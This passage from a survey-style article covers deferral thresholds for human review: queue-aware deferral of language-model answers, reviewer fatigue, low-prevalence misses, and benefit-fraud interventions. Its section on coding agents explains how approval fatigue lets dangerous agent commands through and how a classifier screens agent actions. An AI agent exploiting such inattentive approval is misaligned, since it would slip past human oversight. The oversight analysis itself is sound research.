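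In one test, Wu and colleagues trained two classifiers on medical images from different hospitals and used both on images from a third. With the work split equally, the error rate was about 23%. An optimistic benchmark, which learned from all the test images in advance and had no workload limits, had an error rate of 16%. The learned assignments beat random assignment at every split they tried. On a bank marketing dataset, assigning cases in batches of 100 gave slightly fewer errors than assigning them one at a time, but very large batches did worse because the system learned too slowly. These tests assumed equal error costs and immediate feedback, so fraud would be harder.

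Fraudsters also change their tactics. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson (2024) extends cost-sensitive assignment under capacity limits to handle these changes. One of his two methods sends unfamiliar cases straight to analysts, and he reports that both outperform existing approaches, particularly when the data change.

The size of the team can also affect which rule works best. Zeimarani and colleagues compared a rule with fixed thresholds for review and blocking with one that flags fewer payments as the queue grows. The fixed rule did better with six simulated analysts, but its advantage disappeared with three. Matching shifts to the flow of payments also cut the share of alerts that expired before review from 52% to 2% under a fixed rule, with no increase in working hours.

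## Language-model answers: when reviews wait in a queue

Reviews take time, so each case sent to a reviewer can delay the cases behind it. A fixed budget limits the average workload but doesn't account for how many cases are already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm include the queue in the calculation. They study a system that can either answer a question with a language model or pass it to a human expert.

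### A confidence score and three costs

The system asks the model each question 20 times and groups equivalent answers, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. It then picks an answer from the largest group. The confidence score is that group's share of the 20 attempts, so 14 matching answers give a score of 70%. The score has 21 possible levels, in steps of five percentage points, from 0%, when no attempt produces a usable answer, to 100%. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

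Time passes in rounds. In the main experiments, one question arrives in each round, and the system either accepts the model's answer or sends the question to the experts. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each case still in the queue at the start of a round. Between rounds, the experts finish one waiting case with probability 0.35 (the service rate), so in the long run they can review at most 35% of the questions. The queue holds up to eight cases, and when it is full the system must accept the model's answer.

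Saketos and colleagues chose these costs themselves, so an organisation would have to substitute its own. The costs also leave out the computing time for 20 answers per question.

### A threshold that depends on the queue

Let h be the model's accuracy at a given confidence level and c_e the cost of an error. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of c_e(1 − h). Sending the question to an expert costs c_exp for the review, plus D(b), the expected increase in future costs from adding one more case to a queue of b. The system should therefore send the question to an expert when

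c_e(1 − h) > c_exp + D(b).

This is Chow's rule with a penalty for review that rises as the queue grows. The system computes D(b) backwards from the last round, when the only remaining penalty is for cases still waiting in the queue. It uses each round's result to find the best decision in the round before. Saketos and colleagues prove that D(b) never falls as b rises, so a longer queue never justifies more reviews.

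The last round is simple enough to calculate by hand. If b cases are already waiting and the experts take them in order, the new case has to wait for b + 1 completed reviews. Each takes 1/0.35, or about 2.9 rounds, on average. The first round is free because the waiting charge applies only to cases that are still in the queue when the next round starts. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

D(b) = 0.03 × ((b + 1)/0.35 − 1).

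With an empty queue, this is 0.056. Adding the review cost of 0.25 gives a total of 0.306, so review pays only if the model's accuracy is below 0.694. If experts answered immediately, the limit would be 0.75. The general formula, in which μ is the service rate and c_hold the cost of waiting for one round, is

highest accuracy = 1 − [c_exp + (1 − μ)c_hold/μ] / c_e.

The table applies the same calculation to longer queues.

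| Cases already waiting | Expected rounds of paid waiting | Total price of a review | Review if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

An answer with a 50% chance of being right goes to an expert if two cases are waiting, but not if three are. The expected benefit needed to justify a review, and with it the alert threshold, roughly triples between an empty queue and a nearly full one.

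Earlier in the run, the accuracy limits are the same or lower, because an extra case can also delay cases that join the queue after it. Each of those cases can wait about 2.9 rounds longer, which adds a penalty of 0.086. With these penalties, 0.694 is therefore the highest accuracy at which a review is worthwhile at any point in the run.

The queue matters less when the experts work faster. This may explain why, in PixSim, the rule that responded to the queue did relatively better with a smaller team.

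A team should give up more accuracy for a shorter queue when waiting does more harm. Saketos and colleagues simulated a system with ten confidence levels, an error penalty of 2 and a service rate of 0.5. With a waiting penalty of 0.005 per round, experts reviewed 50% of the questions, the queue averaged 2.8 cases and 91.3% of final answers were right. At a penalty of 0.1, the queue averaged 0.75 cases, but the review rate fell to 44% and accuracy to 88.6%. At 0.5, the queue almost disappeared, but accuracy fell to 81.1% because experts reviewed only 23% of the questions.

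### Accepted answers provide no feedback

The rule requires the model's accuracy at each confidence level, which the system doesn't know at first. It can learn this only from reviewed questions, and each result arrives late because the question waits in the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) models a social media platform with the same difficulty. The platform gets no human verdict on posts it doesn't send for review, and gets the other verdicts late when reviewers are busy.

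Suppose a system estimates accuracy by the share of reviewed answers that were right, starting from zero, and that at some confidence level the model is right only 30% of the time. If the first answer reviewed is right, the estimate jumps to 100% and the system starts to accept every answer at that level without review. Unless other answers from that level are already in the queue, it never gets the evidence to correct the estimate. Each accepted answer then has an expected cost of 0.70, although with an empty queue a review might cost as little as 0.31.

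An estimate that is too low corrects itself. If the first answer is wrong, the estimate stays at zero, so the experts keep seeing questions from that level and the estimate can rise. A system that relies on the plain average can therefore get stuck only with an estimate that is too high.

The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate. Suppose n reviews at one confidence level have found that a share ĥ of the answers were right. The algorithm takes the lowest accuracy q, between 0 and ĥ, that satisfies

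n · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where T is the total number of rounds and

kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ log(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) log((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q)).

The second expression, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals the observed share ĥ and grows as q moves away from it. More reviews make the condition stricter and bring q closer to ĥ. The algorithm uses these low estimates in the deferral rule, including when it calculates future costs.

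With 100,000 rounds, the right side of the condition is about 14. If every reviewed answer is right, the estimate is almost zero after one review and only 0.25 after ten, and it first exceeds 0.694 after 39. If 80% of the reviewed answers are right, the estimate is 0.24 after 20 reviews and 0.63 after 200, passes 0.694 after about 490, and reaches 0.75 after 2,000.

This caution uses up expert time. Halfway through one run on medical questions, with two cases in the queue, KL-PBD was still sending questions with scores up to 30% to experts. A system given the true accuracies would have accepted every answer with a score above 5%.

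A variant called KL-PBD+ needs less evidence. It replaces the 14 with the logarithm of the ratio of questions received at that level to completed reviews. With 1,000 questions and 200 reviews, 80% of them correct, its estimate is 0.75 instead of 0.63. If the system then accepts every answer at that level, the estimate slowly falls, reaching 0.71 after 10,000 questions, so the variant can resume reviews at a level it has left unchecked for a long time.

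KL-PBD has no such mechanism. Once it has enough evidence to accept answers at some level regardless of the queue, it gets no new evidence about them. This is safe if the model's accuracy stays the same, as Saketos and colleagues assume. If a new version of the model does worse at that level, the system may never detect the change. A team could guard against this by sending experts a small random sample of the answers that the rule would accept. Another method in the experiments does this, with a probability that falls to 2% by the 10,000th round. Its costs were higher than KL-PBD's on every dataset, but Saketos and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, so the comparison isn't a fair test of random checks.

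### How much learning costs

Regret is the extra expected cost of a system that has to learn, compared with the best policy for someone who already knows the accuracy at each level. A regret of 100 is equivalent to 100 additional wrong answers. Saketos and colleagues prove two upper bounds for KL-PBD with K confidence levels and T rounds:

R_T = O(K log T / γ) and R_T = Õ(√(KT)).

The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor, and the tilde means it also leaves out logarithmic factors. In the first bound, γ is the smallest non-zero gap between the accuracy at any level and any threshold that the best policy uses. If γ stays the same, each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds the same amount to the bound. A small gap makes learning slow, because it takes many reviews to tell an accuracy of 0.68 from a threshold of 0.69. The threshold varies with the queue and the time left,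 so the accuracy at some level may well be very close to one of its values.

The second bound holds however small the gap is. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per question tends to zero. Saketos and colleagues also show that no algorithm can achieve much better rates in general.

These results describe how regret grows but predict its size poorly. With the costs above and 100,000 questions spread evenly over 21 levels, the full formula behind the second result gives a bound of about 23,000. In the experiments, KL-PBD's regret was between 100 and 452.

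### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

The experiments used small models from Alibaba's Qwen family and three sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains 8,792 school mathematics problems, the version of NuminaMath used here has about 9,100 competition problems, and MedMCQA has 187,005 multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical examinations. For each combination, Saketos and colleagues simulated 100 runs of 100,000 questions, drawn at random with repetition.

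The confidence score was useful for mathematics. On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen3 model's scores were close to its actual accuracy. On MedMCQA, accuracy was nearly the same at all scores below 100%. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

The table gives the average regret. The greedy method uses the plain average of past reviews. The "score as accuracy" method assumes the score is calibrated and never updates that assumption. The last column shows KL-PBD+ without an allowance for waiting.

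| Questions | Model | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Score as accuracy | KL-PBD+, queue ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 71 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 2,228 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen3-4B | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 4,985 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen3-0.6B | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 21,540 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 5,248 |
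| MedMCQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,832 |

On MedMCQA, treating the score as accurate led to 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+. For the larger model, this is equivalent to about 2.5 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The extra regret came from answers that were not unanimous. On these questions, an answer with a seemingly safe score of 90% was hardly more reliable than one with a score of 40%. Unanimous answers did not add to the regret because they were 79% accurate, which makes their expected error penalty 0.21. That is less than the penalty for a review, so the system should accept them anyway.

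In two of the six rows, where the scores were better calibrated, the method that trusted them without learning had lower regret than KL-PBD, which used many reviews to confirm what the scores already indicated. A team with past questions and correct answers can check the calibration before launch and, if it is good, may not need such a cautious learner.

The greedy method's regret varied widely between runs, from 11 to 10,658 in one experiment with an older Qwen model. The runs with the fewest reviews tended to have the highest regret, as we would expect if a few lucky early answers cut off the feedback. The problem can also be hard to notice at first. With the larger model on GSM8K, the greedy method had a regret of 40 after 10,000 questions, compared with 43 for KL-PBD. In runs of 200,000 questions, the greedy method's regret was 831, compared with 111 for KL-PBD.

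Ignoring the queue had the largest effect. For the smaller model on MedMCQA, even unanimous answers were right less than 75% of the time, so a review was always worthwhile if waiting was ignored. A system that ignored waiting would have sent almost every question to experts, who could handle only about a third of them. A full queue of eight adds a penalty of 0.24 per round, or 24,000 over the whole run, which accounts for most of the regret in the bottom row. The exception is the larger model on GSM8K, whose answers were right about 95% of the time and seldom needed review.

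A separate test varied the service rate for the larger model on 50,000 MedMCQA questions. At a rate of 0.2, KL-PBD+ had a regret of 36, compared with 8,605 for the version that ignored the queue. Both had a regret of 42 when the experts finished every review before the next question arrived, so a team whose reviewers always keep up gains nothing from a threshold that depends on the queue.

### If the experts make mistakes

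These calculations assume that experts are always right. If they were wrong 5% of the time, a review would be worth 0.05 less, and the highest model accuracy at which a review is worthwhile would fall from 0.694 to 0.644. The system would also learn from incorrect labels. If the experts' mistakes were independent of the model's, a model with 80% accuracy would appear to be right only about 76% of the time, so too many cases would go to review. If experts and the model tended to make the same mistakes, the system would overestimate the model's accuracy.

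The calculations also assume that all reviews take the same time on average. Saketos and colleagues point out that questions the model answers with low confidence may be harder for people too. If so, the cases most in need of review would also cause the longest delays, and the penalty assigned to a review would have to depend on the question as well as the queue.

### Alerts that only prompt a request

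In the queue model, an expert reviews every flagged case and no others. Many alerts have a weaker effect. A hospital might remind high-risk patients to book a screening appointment, but some will ignore the reminder, and other patients will book without one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a threshold chosen without accounting for this behaviour can leave staff idle or give them more requests than they can handle.

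In the paper's example, each of 100 people requests a service with probability 0.1, or 0.6 after an alert. Their chances of needing the service are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the alert score ranks people perfectly by that chance. Flagging the top 40% produces 40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.1 = 30 requests on average. With 40 places, 10 stay empty. With 10 places, assigned to requesters at random, 20 people miss out, and those who get a place may need it less than those who don't.

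The table extends the example. The last three columns give the expected number of people served who need the service.

| Share flagged | Requests | Share of requesters who need the service | 10 places | 20 places | 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 15 | 65% | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 70% | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 71% | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
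| 40% | 30 | 70% | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| 60% | 40 | 65% | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| 100% | 60 | 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 places, flagging 60% of people is best. This exactly fills the places and helps 26 people who need the service, compared with 21 when 40% are flagged. With 10 places, the best share is about 30%, but this helps only 0.1 more people than flagging 40%. In this comparison, idle places therefore reduce the number of people helped much more than overload does.

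Matching requests to capacity isn't always right either. With 10 places, unprompted requests already fill the service, so a manager avoiding excess demand would flag nobody. This would help only 5 people who need the service instead of 7.1. Alerts are still useful when the service is full because they change who asks. If too few people receive one, unprompted requests take up many of the places, but if too many do, people with less need compete with those who need the service most.

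Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold is the lower of two values. The first maximizes the average value of a request, and the second brings in just enough requests to fill the places. In the example, the first threshold flags about 29% of people at any capacity. The second flags nobody with 10 places, 20% with 20 places and 60% with 40. Because a lower threshold flags more people, the best policy flags about 29%, 29% and 60% at these three capacities. If nobody requests the service without an alert, the best policy is to fill the places with the highest-scoring people.

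They also simulated warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records from eight New York hospitals. In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift and can check only some of them. Always flagging the top 20% or 40% of patients led to up to 40% fewer sepsis cases being found in time than using the best threshold. The probability of a check was again 0.1 without an alert and 0.6 with one. These figures came from discussions with a clinician at the hospitals, so a hospital would need to measure its own before relying on the results.

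The choice of model also depended on how many patients the assistant could check. One model had an AUC of 0.826, meaning that it gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 82.6% of the time. Another had an AUC of 0.806 but was better at ranking the patients near the top. When the assistant could check between 10 and 30 patients, the second model found 13% more cases on average, and up to 23% more.

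The analysis covers a single period, so requests beyond capacity don't join a queue. It also assumes that staff serve requests in random order. If they always served the requests with the highest scores first, people with less need couldn't crowd out people with more, and in one of the simulations flagging everyone was then best. That result assumes that an alert is just as persuasive when everyone gets one.

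## Wildlife photographs and approval prompts: how alerts change the reviewer

The rule for fallible reviewers treats the reviewer's expected loss on each case as fixed. In practice, that loss also depends on what the screen shows, what else is in the queue and how many cases the reviewer has already handled. Redesigning the alert changes the screen, and moving the threshold changes the queue and the workload, so either change can make the same reviewers perform better or worse.

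### Telling reviewers that the model has deferred

In the Snapshot Serengeti project, volunteers label photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. About seven in ten photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, describe a system that filters out the empty photographs and sends one to a person when the model's score lies between two cutoffs. They set the budget for human review at 1% of photographs, or about 1,000 a month, which takes a person three hours at most.

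They chose the cutoffs using labels that volunteers had already given. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of photographs and the model on 97.2%. But the volunteers had worked without a model, so their labels couldn't show how people behave when a system passes them its hard cases.

To find out, Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person practised on ten examples with the model's advice, which was wrong once, and then judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred. They saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions, in which the screen showed nothing about the model, a note that it had deferred, its prediction, or both. The researchers didn't tell participants that the model had deferred all 80. They had picked the photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

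| What the screen showed | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| A note that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The approximate figures follow from averages that the paper gives for pairs of conditions.)

The note alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they have no response-time data to confirm this.

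The prediction did harm because the same photographs were difficult for people and the model. With no message, participants agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it had right and 44.9% of those it had wrong. The prediction could therefore change more answers when it was wrong. It raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the photographs the model had right and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. Both changes are close to what we would expect if about one in six of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with the prediction adopted it.

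At these rates, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than 63% of the flagged cases. In the full set of deferred photographs, it was right on 57.7%. A lower threshold would add easier photographs and might raise that figure above 63%, so whether to show the prediction can depend on the threshold.

The results also show that an estimate based on reviewers' ordinary accuracy can greatly overstate the benefit of review. On 1,000 deferred photographs, the model would make about 423 errors. Reviewers with their ordinary accuracy of 96.1% would make 39, so review would appear to remove 384 errors. With an accuracy of 61.9%, as in the best condition, they would make 381 errors and remove only 42. With 56.5%, they would make 435, which is 12 more than the model. These figures are rough, because the model was wrong slightly more often on the test photographs than on deferred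 photographs in general, and because the participants were less practised than the project's volunteers. Most of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the photographs, but the message on the screen affects whether review still gives a small gain.

Bondi and colleagues' own tuning avoided the worst of this error because it used the labels volunteers had given each photograph. It therefore allowed for difficulty, but not for the effect of the message on reviewers. The researchers also gave the survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the other effects differed, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in other datasets or with more skilled reviewers.

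### When most alerts are harmless

Lowering the threshold adds cases that are less suspect, so real problems make up a smaller share of the queue. In the ten-band example, 40% of the flagged predictions are errors with a budget of 10%, but only 18% with a budget of 50%. In airport screening, well below 1% of bags contain a threat.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to search pictures for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), they missed 7% of targets at the 50% frequency and 30% at the 1% frequency. The same paper lists later experiments that found the effect with road hazards, baggage scans and skin lesions. Training does not remove the effect,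 which Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found in airport staff in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon. A strict threshold flags 160 bags, 80 of them with weapons. If screeners miss 7% of those weapons, they find 74. A loose threshold flags 9,500 bags, 95 of them with weapons, so 1% of the flagged bags contain a weapon. If screeners miss 30% of those weapons, they find about 66. The looser threshold requires 59 times as many reviews and finds eight fewer weapons. It would find more only if the miss rate stayed below about 22%.

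The best test with professionals comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them each read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

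The two readings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second one was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, since people should try harder when the patients seem real. They could not run the whole comparison in the clinic, because radiologists would immediately notice if half of the patients had cancer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether rarity makes people worse at telling a target from a harmless case or makes them demand more evidence before they report one. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, with an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets did not change reliably. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because the largest effects came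 from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Greater caution should reduce false alarms as well as detections. In the mammogram study, false alarms on healthy cases fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic. If greater caution had been the only change, standard signal detection formulas predict a fall to about 10%. Something else probably also made the clinical readings less accurate, although with only 50 healthy cases, chance could explain part of the gap.

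Immediate feedback makes the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after each case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that a harmless case was harmless, which teaches people not to expect targets. In some experiments where people sorted one item at a time without feedback, they instead widened their idea of a target as targets became scarce. A content moderator who never learns the outcome might therefore start to remove harmless posts instead of missing hateful ones. Most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of cases, so they are weak evidence about a team whose queue goes from 40% errors to 18%.

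Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one laboratory, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one, which inserted short runs with many targets and immediate feedback, increased the detection of rare targets, and it also raised the number of false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 participants at 10% and 50% target prevalence and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If that is right, asking reviewers to be less cautious will not be enough. A higher threshold helps with either cause because it removes harmless cases from the queue.

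### A reviewer who tires

A lower threshold also gives each reviewer more cases per shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* describes a reviewer's accuracy as a curve that depends on n, the number of cases reviewed so far in a session of L cases. During a short warm-up, while n is at most aL, accuracy rises from w₀ to a peak:

w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n/aL)².

After that, it declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor, w_base:

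w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(n − bL)]).

The number b sets the midpoint of the decline, and k sets its steepness. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%, with a = 0.05, b = 0.375 and k = 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, this reviewer is about 96% accurate at the 20th review, 83% at the 40th and 73% at the 60th.

The table applies this curve to the ten-band example. It divides the 1,000 predictions into ten sessions of 100, each with the same mix of cases and a rested reviewer. A budget of 20% then means 20 reviews per session. For comparison, the last column assumes a reviewer whose error rate stays at 5%.

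| Budget | Average error rate of the tiring reviewer | Errors left, tiring reviewer | Errors left, constant 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.6% | 64 | 65 |
| 20% | 3.3% | 45 | 48 |
| 30% | 4.6% | 39 | 40 |
| 40% | 6.8% | 43 | 36 |
| 50% | 9.6% | 58 | 35 |
| 60% | 12.2% | 79 | 36 |
| 70% | 14.5% | 105 | 38 |

With the tiring reviewer, the total loss is lowest at a budget of 30%. Doubling the budget to 60% roughly doubles the number of errors, and at 70% the system makes more errors than it would without review. A team that assumed a constant 5% would choose a budget of 50% and expect 35 errors, but it would get 58.

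With fatigue, as with a queue, an extra review affects the ones after it. If a reviewer takes one extra case in the morning, every later review that day moves one step along the fatigue curve. Whenever the extra case arrives, the expected number of reviewer errors rises by the error rate of one more review at the end of the session. The system should therefore compare the model's chance of error with the reviewer's at the end of the session, even if the reviewer is still fresh. In the example, the 31st review has a 10% chance of error, while the model is wrong on 9% of the next band, so review should stop after 30 cases.

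The paper's method, FALCON, learns a policy of this kind by trial and error in simulated sessions. At each step, the system sees an image and the number of cases the reviewer has handled, then chooses whether the model or the reviewer answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. A constraint keeps the share of reviewed cases within a range, such as 55% to 65%. Two multipliers enforce this constraint and work like λ. One rises when the share is too high and increases the penalty for each review, while the other rises when the share is too low and increases the reward for each review.

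The tests compared FALCON with four methods that assume constant human accuracy, using four sets of images and measuring accuracy averaged over all budgets from 0% to 100%. FALCON beat the best alternative on every set, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the lead was larger when the reviewer tired faster. When each method could train on the fatigue pattern used in the test, the lead was 0.8 points for a reviewer who stayed above 80% accuracy, 3.8 points for one with normal fatigue, and 5.0 points for one whose accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases. Tracking fatigue therefore helps little if shifts are short enough to prevent it.

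These experiments simulated reviewer fatigue without human participants. The computer replaced the correct answer with a random wrong one with probability 1 − w(n). Every image is therefore equally hard for the simulated reviewer, whereas Bondi and colleagues' participants struggled with the photographs that the model got wrong. The simulated reviewer also never recovers within a session, so the results cannot show the value of a break. One test used a published curve for radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but the reviewer was still simulated. The results show that a policy can exploit a predictable decline, but not how steep the decline is for any real team.

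The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers instead of assuming a particular curve, and sends the reviewer fewer cases when that record gets worse. It could also adapt to a reviewer who recovers after lunch. Selective feedback is a problem here too, because the system may not detect a recovery if a bad run has stopped the flow of cases.

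Mou and colleagues cite nine people as evidence that accuracy drifts. These people labelled everyday pictures and passed the attention checks, but their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. When the largest declines are picked from a big group, some will always be due to chance. Their experiments, too, use simulated reviewers, although some of the drift curves come from real annotators.

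### Approval prompts for coding agents

Coding agents use a language model to write and run code, and many ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. An agent that asks about almost every action has an alert threshold close to zero. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue," meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

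Developers report very high approval rates for permission prompts. In March 2026, Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* reported Anthropic's figure that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%. Anthropic used the higher figure to justify changing the default so that a classifier screens actions in place of most prompts. It acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

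A user who approves 97% of requests may be careful or careless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 20 safe requests that seem unnecessary, and so approves 970 and removes all of the loss. A careless user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 970, but stops a dangerous request only about once in every 3,300 prompts, which removes 3% of the loss.

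The rate can prove inattention only when dangerous requests outnumber refusals. If a share d of requests is dangerous and users refuse a share r of all requests, then they approve at least 1 − r/d of the dangerous ones. If r is 3% and d is 5%, users must have approved at least 40% of the dangerous requests, but if d is 1%, they may have approved none.

Figures from OpenAI suggest that d may be small. In a sample from March 2026, an automated reviewer approved 99.1% of requests by the company's Codex agent to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. A program doesn't get tired, so a high approval rate can arise without fatigue. But the reviewer could overlook dangerous requests, and the sample came from OpenAI's own staff, whose requests may be more routine than other people's.

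To measure attention, a researcher needs requests known to be dangerous. The website Hyrax reports such a test from Anthropic's August study, in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. These results are much better evidence of inattentive approval than the 97% figure.

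The decline might come from tiredness or from learning that nearly every prompt is harmless. A team could separate these causes by varying the share of dangerous prompts while keeping session length fixed. The remedy depends on the cause, because breaks help against tiredness, but even a rested user would learn to expect harmless prompts after a long run of them.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. This doesn't follow from the two rates, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem, and a single command gives fewer reasons to object.

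Evans and colleagues tested reviewers by planting cases with known answers, and they suggest making this a routine audit. Other teams can do the same, and for a coding agent the planted case could be a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. The planted cases have to stay rare. If real problems make up 1% of the queue and planted ones another 5%, reviewers see six times as many targets as usual. That may make them more alert, and the audit would then underestimate how much they normally miss.

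## Benefit claims and software agents: when stepping in fails or does harm

A reviewer can confirm that an alert is right and still be unable to prevent the loss. A benefits officer may discover that a claimant started a new job months ago, but by then the agency has already paid out most of the money and has little chance of getting it back. The perfect-reviewer assumption hides this problem because it assumes both that the reviewer recognises every bad case and that recognising one removes the whole loss. The assumption is reasonable when the loss comes from a wrong label that the reviewer can replace. It often fails when the intervention is a phone call, an investigation or a warning, because the result then depends on what happens afterwards.

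### What an intervention is worth

Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, separate the two questions for business processes such as loan applications and benefit claims. After each recorded event in a case, their system estimates the probability p that the case will end badly. If p reaches a threshold, the system raises an alarm and a member of staff intervenes. Four quantities determine whether this saves money:

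- c_out is the cost of a bad outcome.
- c_in is the cost of an intervention, such as staff time.
- c_com is the extra cost of a needless intervention, such as losing a customer whose card the bank blocked by mistake.
- eff is the effectiveness of the intervention, the share of c_out that it avoids.

| | Case would end badly | Case would end well |
|---|---|---|
| Staff intervene | c_in + (1 − eff) · c_out | c_in + c_com |
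| Staff do nothing | c_out | 0 |

An intervention always costs c_in. With probability p it saves eff · c_out, and with probability 1 − p it adds c_com. It therefore lowers the expected cost when p · eff · c_out > c_in + (1 − p) · c_com, which gives the threshold

p > (c_in + c_com) / (eff · c_out + c_com).

With full effectiveness and no cost for needless interventions, this is Chow's rule. The right side is below 1 only if

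eff · c_out > c_in.

If this condition fails, no threshold is worth using, because intervening costs at least as much as it saves even when the alarm is certain to be right. Teinemaa and colleagues derive the same condition by adding up the costs over all cases.

Suppose a bad outcome costs 1,000 euros, an intervention costs 100 euros, and a needless intervention costs an extra 50 euros. If interventions prevent the entire loss from a bad outcome, staff should intervene when its probability exceeds 14%. The threshold rises to 27% if interventions prevent half of the loss and to 60% if they prevent a fifth. If they prevent only a tenth, staff should never intervene.

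Under a fixed budget, the ranking of cases doesn't change if effectiveness is the same for every case and needless interventions have no extra cost. Reviewers see the same cases but prevent less. If effectiveness varies, the ranking can change. A case with an 80% risk and 10% effectiveness has an expected saving of 80 euros before the cost of intervening, while one with a 40% risk and 60% effectiveness has an expected saving of 240 euros. The alert score should therefore be the expected saving, p · eff · c_out − (1 − p) · c_com. The threshold η is then c_in, or higher if staff time is scarce.

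### Stopping unemployment benefits in time

One of the datasets comes from UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, explain that some claimants don't report a new job, and that others give the wrong salary for one. The agency can ask for the excess back but rarely gets it. To investigate, an employee has to search several computer systems and check with the old and new employers, which takes a lot of time. The agency has no competitors to whom it could lose a claimant, so the cost model sets c_com to zero. (It also leaves out the trouble that a needless investigation causes the claimant.)

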